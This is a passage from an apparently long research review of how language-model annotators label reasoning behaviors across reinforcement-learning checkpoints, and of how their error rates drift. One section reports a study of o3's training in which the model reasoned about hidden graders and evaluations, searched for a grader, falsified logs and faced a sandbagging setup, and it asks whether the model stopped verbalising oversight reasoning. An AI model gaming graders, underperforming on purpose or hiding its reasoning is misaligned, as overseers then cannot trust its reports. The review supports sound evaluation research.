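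Mistral-Small-24B's rise is harder to explain in this way. False alarms alone could produce it only if GPT-4o had wrongly flagged almost none of the early traces and about half of the late ones. The printed trace from this model also contains a clear check, in which the model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another possibility. So at least part of the rise is real, though exactly how much is unknown.

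### The same prompt in 2026

Tan and colleagues adapted the GPT-4o prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a two-phase method. The first phase made the model's wrong answers less likely while leaving the question out of the update, and it lasted 10 to 25 steps in the best-performing versions. The second phase was ordinary reinforcement learning. The two-phase method gave better results on average. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 57.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

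According to GPT-4o's labels on AIME 2025, the two-phase method also produced faster growth and higher final frequencies for all four behaviors. Comparing two methods at the same point in training is fair only if the annotator has equal error rates on the text from each. The two-phase method led to longer responses, which can raise the false-positive rate for every behavior at once. More thorough reasoning can likewise raise the true rate for every behavior, so the fact that all four curves moved together doesn't favor either explanation. The paper reports no human labels that could help distinguish between them.

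Its most striking numbers come from a different method, which used simple text rules to classify thoughts. After 20 training steps of the first phase, Qwen3-4B produced 14.89 times as many "transition" thoughts as before and 6.54 times as many "reflection" thoughts. A reasoning step counted as a transition if it began with "Alternatively" or mentioned "another approach". It counted as reflection if it began with "Wait" or contained a phrase such as "make sure" or "seems right", whether or not the model then checked anything. *SimpleRL-Zoo* had warned a year earlier that such keywords are only weakly related to reflection and verification.

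The large multiples may also partly reflect a low starting count. The team used Qwen3 in its "non-thinking" mode, which skips extended reasoning, so these phrases were presumably rare at the start, and even a small absolute increase would produce a large multiple. An advantage of the rules over a language model is that anyone can apply them to every checkpoint and get the same result, but their error rates can still change with the trained model's phrasing.

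### When behaviors compete for a share

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, backtracking fell over training from more than 30% of the behaviors the annotator listed to just above 10%. The paper describes verification and enumeration as stable and subgoal setting as rising slightly, and concludes that training preserved the core reasoning behaviors while removing unnecessary backtracking.

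A real change in one behavior changes the shares of all the others, and so does an error in labeling it. If an annotator lists C instances of behaviors in total, and then adds δ false instances of one behavior (or misses some, which makes δ negative), the share of every other behavior is multiplied by C/(C + δ). In the invented example below, the model behaves identically at both checkpoints, but the annotator's recall for backtracking drops from 0.9 to 0.3, while its recall for every other behavior stays at 0.9.

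| | Real instances at both checkpoints | Labeled early | Early share | Labeled late | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 30 | 27 | 30% | 9 | 12.5% |
| Verification | 30 | 27 | 30% | 27 | 37.5% |
| Enumeration | 20 | 18 | 20% | 18 | 25% |
| Subgoal setting | 20 | 18 | 20% | 18 | 25% |

The total falls from 90 labels to 72, so the shares of the other three behaviors all rise by a quarter. The model would appear to backtrack less and to check and plan more, when only the annotator had changed. The ratio of verification to enumeration stays at 1.5, because an error in the backtracking labels affects both shares equally. Plotting the raw counts would also have shown that the change was in the backtracking labels.

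Shares have to add up to 100%, so the 20 or so points that backtracking lost must appear elsewhere, and raw counts might show where. If verification and enumeration were stable and subgoal setting rose only slightly, most of those points went to behaviors the paper did not plot. The prompt invited the annotator to report any other beneficial behavior it noticed, and the resulting list has 14 names. Several overlap, such as "Creative Analogy and Abstraction" and "Creative Analogies and Abstractions". The more freely the annotator adds labels like these, the smaller backtracking's share becomes.

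The shares could also have stayed stable while the model used each behavior less often. With the settings used for the behavior graph, the average AIME response shrank from about 16,000 tokens to about 5,300. If each response contained half as many behaviors and verification kept the same share, the model verified half as often per response. The labels therefore support a claim about the mix of behaviors, but not the claim that training preserved the behaviors.

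The decline in backtracking has some independent support. Words such as "recheck", "retry" and "rethink" also became less frequent per token, and the paper notes that many of its keywords indicate backtracking. The two methods could still share an error, because a model that learns to write tersely may revise its work without stating that it has done so, and both a keyword list and a language model could then miss the revision. The keywords became more frequent again later in training, while the responses stayed short.

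### One label for every step

*Apriel-Reasoner* avoids the problem of a changing total. GPT-5.4 divided each trace into steps, then gave each step exactly one of eight labels. Four of the labels were the behaviors from the Countdown study. The others were problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer, and a non-productive category for steps that only repeat an established result.

| Share of steps | Before training | After training |
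|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% |
| Setup, forward reasoning and final answer (the remainder) | about 67% | about 69% |

The number of steps per trace was similar before and after training, so a larger share for a category also means more steps of that type. A mislabeled step still affects two of the eight categories, because it is missing from one and wrongly counted in another.

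The boundary between verification and non-productive steps deserves the most attention because the first category grew while the second shrank. Under the prompt, the annotator must double-check every label and change it to non-productive if the step's conclusion already appeared earlier, even if the step looks like verification. But a successful check often ends by repeating the result it has confirmed. The annotator has to decide whether the model tested the result again or only restated it, and the step's wording could easily affect that decision. After training, the model used about 35% fewer tokens per step in its correct responses. If the annotator tended to label wordy checks as non-productive and terse ones as verification, the labels would show more verification and fewer non-productive steps even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

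Dividing traces into steps may introduce another difference, because the prompt allowed the annotator to return only the opening part of a trace that was too long to cover in one response. The base model's traces were at greater risk of this, since they averaged 16,600 tokens on AIME 2025 and the trained model's averaged 11,300. Checks and repetitions often come after a first answer, so cutting a trace short would tend to remove them. If more base traces were cut short, the rise in verification would look too large and the fall in non-productive steps would look too small.

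The paper calls these results descriptive, says they do not establish a causal mechanism, and draws no separate conclusion from the rise in backward chaining. That caution seems right, because a modest shift in the annotator's errors could explain changes of one to three percentage points. The study also compares only two models, so it cannot show whether the changes happened gradually during training.

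### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In a study published in March 2026 on OpenAI's alignment research blog and by Apollo Research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a safety-relevant behavior they call metagaming. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario presented to the model. An example is reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the reasoning is wrong about the tests or doesn't settle whether the model is in training, an evaluation or real use.

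They examined a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model said it was in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of these evaluations were part of the training. On capability evaluations, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by a monitor that read the model's reasoning, increased on both kinds of evaluation.

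The zero on capability evaluations means that the annotator was not adding this label to the model's later writing in general. But the engineering problems in those evaluations may contain few passages that could mislead the annotator, so its false-positive rate on the alignment evaluations could still have changed.

The paper also considers whether longer reasoning explained the trend. In Log Falsification, a task that tests whether the model will falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. This rules out false alarms accumulating over longer traces as the main cause, at least in that task.

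A comparison within another task gives stronger evidence. In one version, the model was told that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the second version, it was told that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Under many possible definitions of evaluation awareness, there was a significant increase over training in the first version only. The task and checkpoints were otherwise the same, so an annotator that had begun to mistake the model's later style for evaluation awareness would probably have found more of it in both versions. This is the most informative check in these six studies, though the control is imperfect because the first version may also prompt more discussion of deployment that resembles evaluation awareness.

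The model also began to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, which the authors noticed only after extensive manual review. They then plotted how often each word referred to something outside the scenario at each checkpoint, and found that both the words and this meaning became more common. An annotator unfamiliar with the new meanings would miss more cases late in training, so the true rise would be larger than the measured one. However, the plot tracks the meaning of only four terms and does not show the monitor's recall.

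Some labeling errors were detectable without human reference labels because two of the labels contradicted each other. By definition, a model that reasons about being in an alignment evaluation is also metagaming, so every sample labeled as alignment-evaluation reasoning should also be labeled as metagaming. A few were not, which the paper attributes to ambiguity that misled the grader. In one of these samples, the model remarked that tasks of this kind had historically involved ethical decisions. Counting such contradictions separately at each checkpoint would take little work and could reveal changes in the grader, but it would catch only errors that make the two labels disagree.

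A model's actions can provide evidence that does not depend on how it writes. Explicit reasoning about reward increased across the tasks, and the model's behavior reportedly changed to match, with the model searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Researchers can find such a search in a command log even if the reasoning never mentions it. Similar records exist whenever a model uses tools, as in the coin-counting trace from ReTool, and researchers can use them to count failures followed by successful reruns at every checkpoint. A reader or an annotator must still decide whether the model understood its error or merely tried something else.

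### When the right label becomes unclear

Human labels would not have settled every question about o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that by the end of this training, the model reasoned about oversight so elaborately that they struggled to answer seemingly simple questions, such as whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. In one passage, the model speculated about how "the evaluation" might score its response and then referred to "the training environment". A person labeling that passage for evaluation awareness would have to guess what the model believed.

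This difficulty affects validation, because careful readers might agree on nearly all the early traces but disagree on many of the late ones, which would make the reference labels less reliable where the curve is highest. The broader definition of metagaming avoids part of the problem, because readers only have to decide whether the model is reasoning about outside oversight. A definition that readers can apply equally well at every checkpoint is worth having even if it is less specific than the original question.

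Even an accurate annotator will miss a behavior that the model stops putting into words. Between the end of the training studied and the released version of o3, metagaming in Log Falsification dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. A perfectly accurate annotator would record the same drop in metagaming in either case, because it labels only what the model wrote.

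## How reinforcement learning changes the text being labeled

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer and doesn't constrain how the model words its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer, picked up new stock phrases and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

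An annotator therefore reads different text at each checkpoint. Its error rates may not change, since a capable annotator may label the late traces as well as the early ones, but each kind of change in the text makes particular errors plausible.

### Longer traces

R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, but they also jumped in length at step 8,200 because DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy rose sharply at the same point. Checks often come late in a response, so the higher limit leaves room for checks that the old one would have cut off. A plotted rate of verification could therefore jump at step 8,200 even if the annotator made no errors and the model's habits had not changed.

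Agents that use tools produce far longer traces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model learned to work over millions of tokens in a single task by compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model can continue in a fresh context window. OpenAI reports that a US government institute saw a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, still making progress on security tasks after 50 million tokens. Researchers would have to split or summarize a trace of that length before an annotator could label it. If they split it, the annotator may see a correction without the error that prompted it, and so not recognize it as a self-correction. A summary can omit a check or include one that never happened. An annotator also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer trace, as the earlier calculations showed.

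### Mixed languages

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to its base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found less language mixing in R1-Zero than DeepSeek's account suggests. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, they gave several models 500 mathematics problems in both Chinese and English and used a set of rules to detect switches between languages. R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its responses to the Chinese problems and in none to the English ones. R1 mixed them in 27.1% of its responses to the Chinese problems, despite being trained with a reward against mixing. The researchers suggest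 that their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, may explain why their results differ from DeepSeek's.

Li and colleagues also followed a small model through training. They measured how many of its responses to English problems mixed languages:

| Training step | 0 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with mixed languages | 25% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

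The training method compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Mixed-language responses scored higher than single-language ones at the first four checkpoints, so training would have favored mixing. They scored lower at step 1,200, but mixing continued to spread. The exact rates deserve some caution because they are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests small samples, and because two larger models that had also learned from R1's outputs never mixed languages on English problems in the team's main test.

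Language switches can occur at the moments that researchers label as verification and backtracking. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese problems, and Li and colleagues found that it often inserted English phrases such as "wait a minute" before a check. It also switched entirely to English when it was stuck or suspected a mistake. An English keyword list would miss a check written wholly in Chinese but find the same check once it began with "wait", so an increase in language mixing could look like an increase in checking. A language model that reads both languages should label these passages more accurately, although it might mistake the switch itself for a change of approach.

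*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found, across more than 80,000 traces, that a more even mix of languages and semantically accurate switching were associated with correct answers, while dense switching was associated with incorrect ones. If language mixing affects an annotator's recall, the annotator's errors will probably differ between successful and failed attempts, which would bias any estimate of whether a behavior helps the model succeed.

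Non-Latin script still appears in the reasoning of newer models. Apollo Research found it in 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The higher rate is still only about one token in 180. It could affect labels if those tokens contain the part of a sentence that identifies the behavior, but is unlikely to matter if they are scattered at random.

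### Private vocabulary and shorthand

Adding o3's private words for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", to the annotator's prompt would probably improve recall late in training. But it could create false alarms at early checkpoints, where "scoreboard" may have its ordinary meaning. A glossary compiled from late traces therefore needs testing on early ones too.

Compressed phrasing, such as Apriel-Reasoner's terser steps, is harder to put in a glossary. A check that once took two sentences may shrink to "15, ok", which an annotator could read as a restated result. Shorthand can also vary with position in a trace. DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, often starts its reasoning on a long puzzle in nearly complete sentences and ends it in notes without verbs. If a model writes like this and its traces get longer, a larger share of the text will be shorthand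 even if its style at each position stays the same.

### Stock phrases

DeepSeek reports a sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" and calls it an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The length limit doubled at about the same time, so some of the increase may have come from longer responses.

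DeepSeek also counted ten words it took as signs of reflection, and their combined count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The list included "but" and "however", which are common in any long explanation. Since the responses were getting longer, the count would have risen even if these words had become no more frequent per line.

DeepSeek's printed example shows why words like "wait" are hard to interpret. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then announces a step-by-step reevaluation and, in the printed excerpt, repeats the opening algebra. An annotator could reasonably label this as verification, backtracking or repetition. Each "wait" that leads to no test is a possible false alarm, as is an empty "let me double-check".

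Counting only the checks that affect the answer is difficult because the text doesn't fully reveal which ones do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defined a reasoning step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, estimated this by repeated sampling, and found that the step's text only partly reveals its importance. Human reference labels would not solve the problem, because a human reader has only the same text. A definition based on whether the model recalculated or tested something, whatever the effect on the answer, is easier to apply.

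### Checks that move into code and tool calls

A model that can run code may stop checking its work in prose. It can substitute a solution into an equation with one line of code, or run a test suite after every edit, without writing that it is checking anything. An annotator that receives only the reasoning will miss these checks. One that also receives the tool calls has to work out what each piece of code was for, which is harder than recognizing a phrase like "let me verify this".

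Suppose an annotator recognizes 90% of checks in prose and 50% of checks in code. If code accounts for a tenth of all checks early in training and half of them later, overall recall drops from 86% to 70%, even though the annotator recognizes each kind as well as before. The measured rate would therefore understate any real growth in checking.

Tool use can also cause false alarms. An agent may rerun a command only because the connection timed out, and a program may print "verified" without having tested anything relevant. Both will probably become more common as a model makes more tool calls.

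### The dispute over unreadable reasoning

These changes leave the text mostly readable, but *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports a much more drastic one. GPT-4o graded the legibility of reasoning from 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and cutting it off once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the illegible part. If reinforcement learning did this to reasoning in general, annotators would struggle most with late checkpoints and hard problems.

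The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist doubted the result for R1 after using the model heavily and finding its reasoning readable. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can host it, and a badly configured server can make it produce strings of nearly random words. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) describes a rerun of Jose's experiment with the same code and grader, but with R1 hosted by Novita instead of Targon. The test used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, and three responses to each. The grader gives higher scores to less legible reasoning.

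| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gave 29.4% for scores of 7 or more, a figure that nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the published data.)

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's setup was at fault, not Novita's. The readable version might have been the damaged one if it alone had been quantized, meaning that it stored the model's weights at lower numerical precision. Jose had recalled that only the providers with readable output labeled their version of R1 as quantized, but Targon and Novita apparently both used 8-bit precision. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had scored 7 or more on average, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with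 48% of Novita's. Novita's overall error rate was only 28.8%, so these questions were also harder. Some of the apparent link between difficulty and illegibility may therefore have come from the server, if long attempts at hard questions gave the fault more chances to appear.

Jose found the rerun convincing, agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also passed on feedback that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though this seemed a smaller problem. The rerun did not cover R1-Zero or QwQ. Jose thought the QwQ results might depend less on the provider, but wasn't confident.

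Other work also suggests that legibility scores depend on the grader. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using language models to detect it. It also reports that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might have been penalizing Chinese words that made sense in context. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded several models on difficult tasks and gave R1 99.2% of the maximum legibility score.

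Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers. This filter would have removed many of the garbled traces in Jose's data, because 42 of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more led to incorrect answers. But the remaining 18 make up about a tenth of the traces with correct or partially correct answers, so the filter alone is unlikely to explain R1's near-perfect score.

An apparent change in style can therefore come from the way researchers ran or graded the model. The same mistake could easily affect a training curve if researchers sampled the early checkpoints on one server and the late ones on another. A faulty second server would put real gibberish into the late traces, and the annotator might well miss more cases there, but training would not be the cause. Jose noted that a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, also reduced illegibility.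 Researchers should run every checkpoint with the same software, numerical precision, temperature and length limit. They can also compare each checkpoint's accuracy with the figure recorded during training, because an unexplained drop may be a sign of a serving fault.

### Whether weaker models can use the traces

Readable text can still be hard to follow if the model skips steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer opening portions of traces that had reached the right answer, and had each small model finish the problem. The small model's average accuracy over all the portions, called transfer utility, measures how much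 the stronger model's written reasoning helps a weaker one, without relying on a grader's ratings.

In another test, small monitors judged whether complete traces were correct. The table gives results for the four most accurate models, including the monitors' F1 scores on math problems that most of the 12 models got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank (of 12) | Monitors' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
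| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.470 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.630 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.846 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility (how useful a model's reasoning is to weaker models) was only −0.39. The paper concludes that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, which is true of GPT-OSS-120B and, to a lesser extent, GPT-OSS-20B. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate models and also among the most useful to weaker ones. Longer traces tended to transfer better, so although extra length gives an annotator more chances to raise false alarms, it may also make the reasoning easier to follow.

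The monitors' F1 scores exaggerate the differences if the more accurate models had fewer wrong traces to find, because precision falls when errors are rare. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a more controlled version, in which a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through a trace and carried it to the conclusion. The gap narrowed, with scores of 0.832 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.934 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. The monitors' precision in mathematics was still higher for models with higher transfer utility. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared after the team accounted for trace length, perhaps because the monitors lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

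This comparison covers finished models that differ in size, training data and intended style, so it doesn't show that a single model's output becomes harder to follow during training. The small models are also far weaker than the annotators in most published studies. Judging whether an argument is correct also differs from recognizing a behavior in it, because a model that can't verify a proof may still detect that the proof includes a check.

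## Do annotators err differently on different models' outputs?

Changes in a model's writing distort a behavior curve only if they change the annotator's error rates. Researchers can test this by giving one fixed annotator the outputs of two models, or of two stages of one model's training, and scoring its labels against known answers. The audit of OLMo-3 did this with 60 sentences from a single run, and Fiedler did it with two finished models. In several larger studies, annotators judge whether an output is correct or whether a hint influenced it, rather than looking for verification or backtracking, so the results apply to behavior curves only by analogy.

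### Images before and after reinforcement learning

One of the most detailed comparisons concerns images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with reinforcement learning to follow prompts more exactly. A typical prompt asks for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The training reward came from GenEval, a program that detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colors and positions.

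For each of 398 new prompts, people judged one image from each model without knowing which model had made it. The trained model's image was chosen at random. The base model's image was the one out of 16 that a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) picked as seeming to fit the prompt best. The study used this design to measure how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. People judged 70.4% of the picked base images and 75.9% of the trained model's images correct, a gap of 5.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3).

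Two automatic judges then labeled the same images. The detector judge works much like the reward. It finds objects with a detector that was not used in training, but names their colors with the same classifier that the reward uses. The vision-language judge answers separate questions about the objects, counts, colors and positions. Bhatnagar later repeated the comparison on a new random sample of images.

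| Judge | Correct images passed (picked base / trained) | Wrong images passed (picked base / trained) | Gap by the judge | Gap by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, first check | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| Vision-language, first check | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Detector, second check | 75.6% / 86.7% | 16.5% / 6.7% | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Vision-language, second check | 93.3% / 94.2% | 40.9% / 6.7% | −3.5 | 6.5 |

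(Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means that the trained model did better.)

If we treat the base model as the earlier checkpoint, the decomposition from earlier shows where each judge went wrong in the first check:

- Detector judge: +4.0 points from the real difference, +7.9 from higher recall on the trained model's images and −1.1 from fewer false alarms, which gives 10.8.
- Vision-language judge: +3.8 points from the real difference, nothing from recall and −4.3 from fewer false alarms, which gives −0.5.

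On the same images, the detector judge doubled the apparent improvement and the vision-language judge hid it. Averaged over both checks, the detector judge overstated the gap by 4.5 points (0.6 to 8.4) and the vision-language judge understated it by 8.0 (4.6 to 11.6). The detector's effect on the gap is less certain because, in the first check, it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the difference in the detector's recall was.

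### How much the picking explains

A training curve normally uses random outputs from every checkpoint, so it matters whether these errors came from reinforcement learning or from the way the base images were chosen.

The vision-language judge's false alarms probably came mostly from how the base images were chosen. A vision-language model had preferred each one to 15 others, so the wrong images among them tended to be wrong in ways that such models overlook. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different model family and one four times as large, were also lenient toward these base images. Raising the first judge's threshold barely helped. In the second check, it still passed 40.0% of the wrong base images but only 5.6% of the trained model's wrong images. Behavior studies can have the same problem if they label only the traces that another model has rated highly.

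Picking does not seem to explain the difference in recall. For 80 of the prompts, a person also labeled a random base image. Both judges passed 78% of the correct random base images, compared with 83% of the correct picks and 90% of the trained model's correct images. Picking therefore appears to have raised recall slightly, which would have narrowed the difference. There were only 46 correct random base images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

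A later check in the same study makes a larger comparison using randomly chosen images. People judged 58.0% of the base model's images correct and 79.1% of the trained model's, a real improvement of 21.1 points. Under the rule that both judges must pass an image, the average rates over all the stored images were 41.2% and 68.0%, an improvement of 26.8 points. If the rule's error rates had been the same for both models, the measured improvement would have been smaller than the real one, so the error rates must have differed. The rule can have passed at most about 71% of the base model's correct images (41.2/58.0), but it passed 83.5% of the trained model's.

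The judges missed about twice as large a share of the correct images from the base model as from the trained model. Reading a sample of the positive labels would not have revealed this difference, because on the 80 prompts, 97% of the random base images that passed both judges were correct, as were all of the trained model's images that passed.

### Why the detector favored the trained model

Most of the difference in the detector's recall came from colors. On prompts that specified a color, the detector passed 81.8% of the trained model's correct images, compared with 60.7% of the correct picks in the first check. On the other prompts, the difference was 4.8 points. Training had rewarded the model for satisfying the same color classifier, so it may have learned to draw colors that the classifier recognizes easily. When an annotator also supplies the training reward, the model learns to produce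 outputs that the annotator wrongly accepts.

The reward program's own labels were the most uneven. On prompts about the objects it was built to recognize, it passed 85.6% of the trained model's correct images and 61.8% of the correct picks. Its labels put the trained model ahead by 16.7 points, compared with 5.8 points by human judgment.

The shared classifier explains only part of the bias. With a color classifier that had no connection to the reward, the detector judge's recall on color prompts still differed by 20.6 points in the first check and 12.6 in the second, compared with 22.8 and 23.1 with the original classifier on the same image files. An annotator that works similarly to the reward can favor the trained model even if it took no part in training.

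Bhatnagar also ruled out object size as an explanation. Larger objects are easier to detect, but the trained model drew smaller ones, covering 17% of the image on average, against 30% for the base model.

Text might show a similar effect. If training rewards traces that word each check clearly as its own step, an annotator could recognize a larger share of checks at late checkpoints, and the curve would rise too steeply. Silent checks would have the opposite effect, as in the Countdown study.

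### Wrong answers from stronger models

For text, the largest comparison covers many models instead of one training run. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. These figures match the fall in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 cited in *Checking the Checkers*. Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it also belongs to the verifier's model family, which may have made the verifier more likely to accept its reasoning.

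The general pattern does not depend on that pair. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, solve problems and verify the solutions of all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about written text. Each verifier explained its reasoning before judging a solution correct or incorrect.

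As the solvers got stronger, nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of their wrong solutions in all three subjects, so the false-positive rate rose a great deal. Recall, the share of correct solutions accepted, rose much less, from mostly above 70% for weak solvers to nearly 100% for strong ones. Both increases inflate the stronger model's apparent success rate.

Problem difficulty can't easily explain the result. A strong solver makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, so comparing all wrong solutions would have mixed the effect of the solver with that of the problem. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every solver had gotten wrong at least once. They drew one wrong solution per solver for each problem, then repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

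This filter always keeps problems whose reference answer is wrong. On such a problem, a strong solver's correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it counts as mistaken. Weak solvers' answers are more likely to be actually wrong, so faulty reference answers could produce some of the drop in specificity. The team used several answer checkers and two language models to recognize correct answers written in unusual forms, but these can't correct a wrong reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. Errors at that rate could not alone account for a fall from 0.68 to 0.17, but they could exaggerate it.

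The same problem can affect the reference labels for a behavior. Suppose the labels wrongly mark 2 traces in every 100 as lacking the behavior. If 50 traces really lack it, about 4% of the apparent negatives are mistakes, but if only 8 lack it, 20% are. As the behavior becomes more common, the annotator's measured false-positive rate will rise even if the annotator labels every trace correctly.

### Why stronger models' errors are harder to detect

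Zhou and colleagues propose that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or stopping without giving an answer. A strong model may instead overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from that mistake, so that nothing in the solution looks wrong. To test this, the team had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, which became less frequent as the solvers got stronger.

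The explanation is plausible, but the test has the same weakness it was meant to explain, because GPT-4.1-mini was also a fixed annotator reading text from models of different strengths. If it missed more errors in the stronger models' solutions, surface errors would have appeared to decline faster than they actually did. Counting errors that a program can find, such as incorrect arithmetic or a missing answer, would be more convincing.

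A stronger annotator might not remove the problem. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reasoned at length before giving a verdict, also rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solvers were stronger. GPT-4o had higher specificity than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from weaker models, but the difference narrowed as the solvers improved. All these verifiers are weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer much about a current annotator from a false-positive rate of 83%. But the comparison suggests that the annotator's strength relative to the model matters, and an annotator that easily catches errors from early checkpoints may have much more difficulty catching errors from late ones.

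The effect may be smaller for behavior labels, since recognizing a check doesn't require solving the problem. But if a stronger model writes more convincing checks that don't test anything, they can mislead an annotator in a similar way.

### When the annotator's own ability limits recall

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether the verifiers accepted correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution. On hard problems they were more likely to get that answer wrong and then reject correct work. According to GPT-4.1-mini, 39.1% of GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting correct solutions to hard problems contained a mistake of this kind.

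On some of the hardest reasoning problems, the verifiers did worse than chance. The team explains this with an extreme case. Suppose a question has three options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that give that answer. It accepts no correct solutions, so its recall is 0. If wrong solutions are spread evenly over the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so its false-positive rate is 0.5 and Youden's J is −0.5. Any real increase in accuracy would then appear as a decrease. With ten options, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.11 and J about −0.11.

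This could affect any behavior that an annotator can recognize only by understanding the problem. For example, to decide whether a model abandoned a failing approach, the annotator may need to know that the approach was failing. If it misjudges this on hard problems, its recall will again depend on the mix of problems that the positive cases come from.

### One reader over 800 training steps

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 800 steps on several kinds of data. At successive checkpoints, the same annotator, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether a hint had influenced the trained model's answer.

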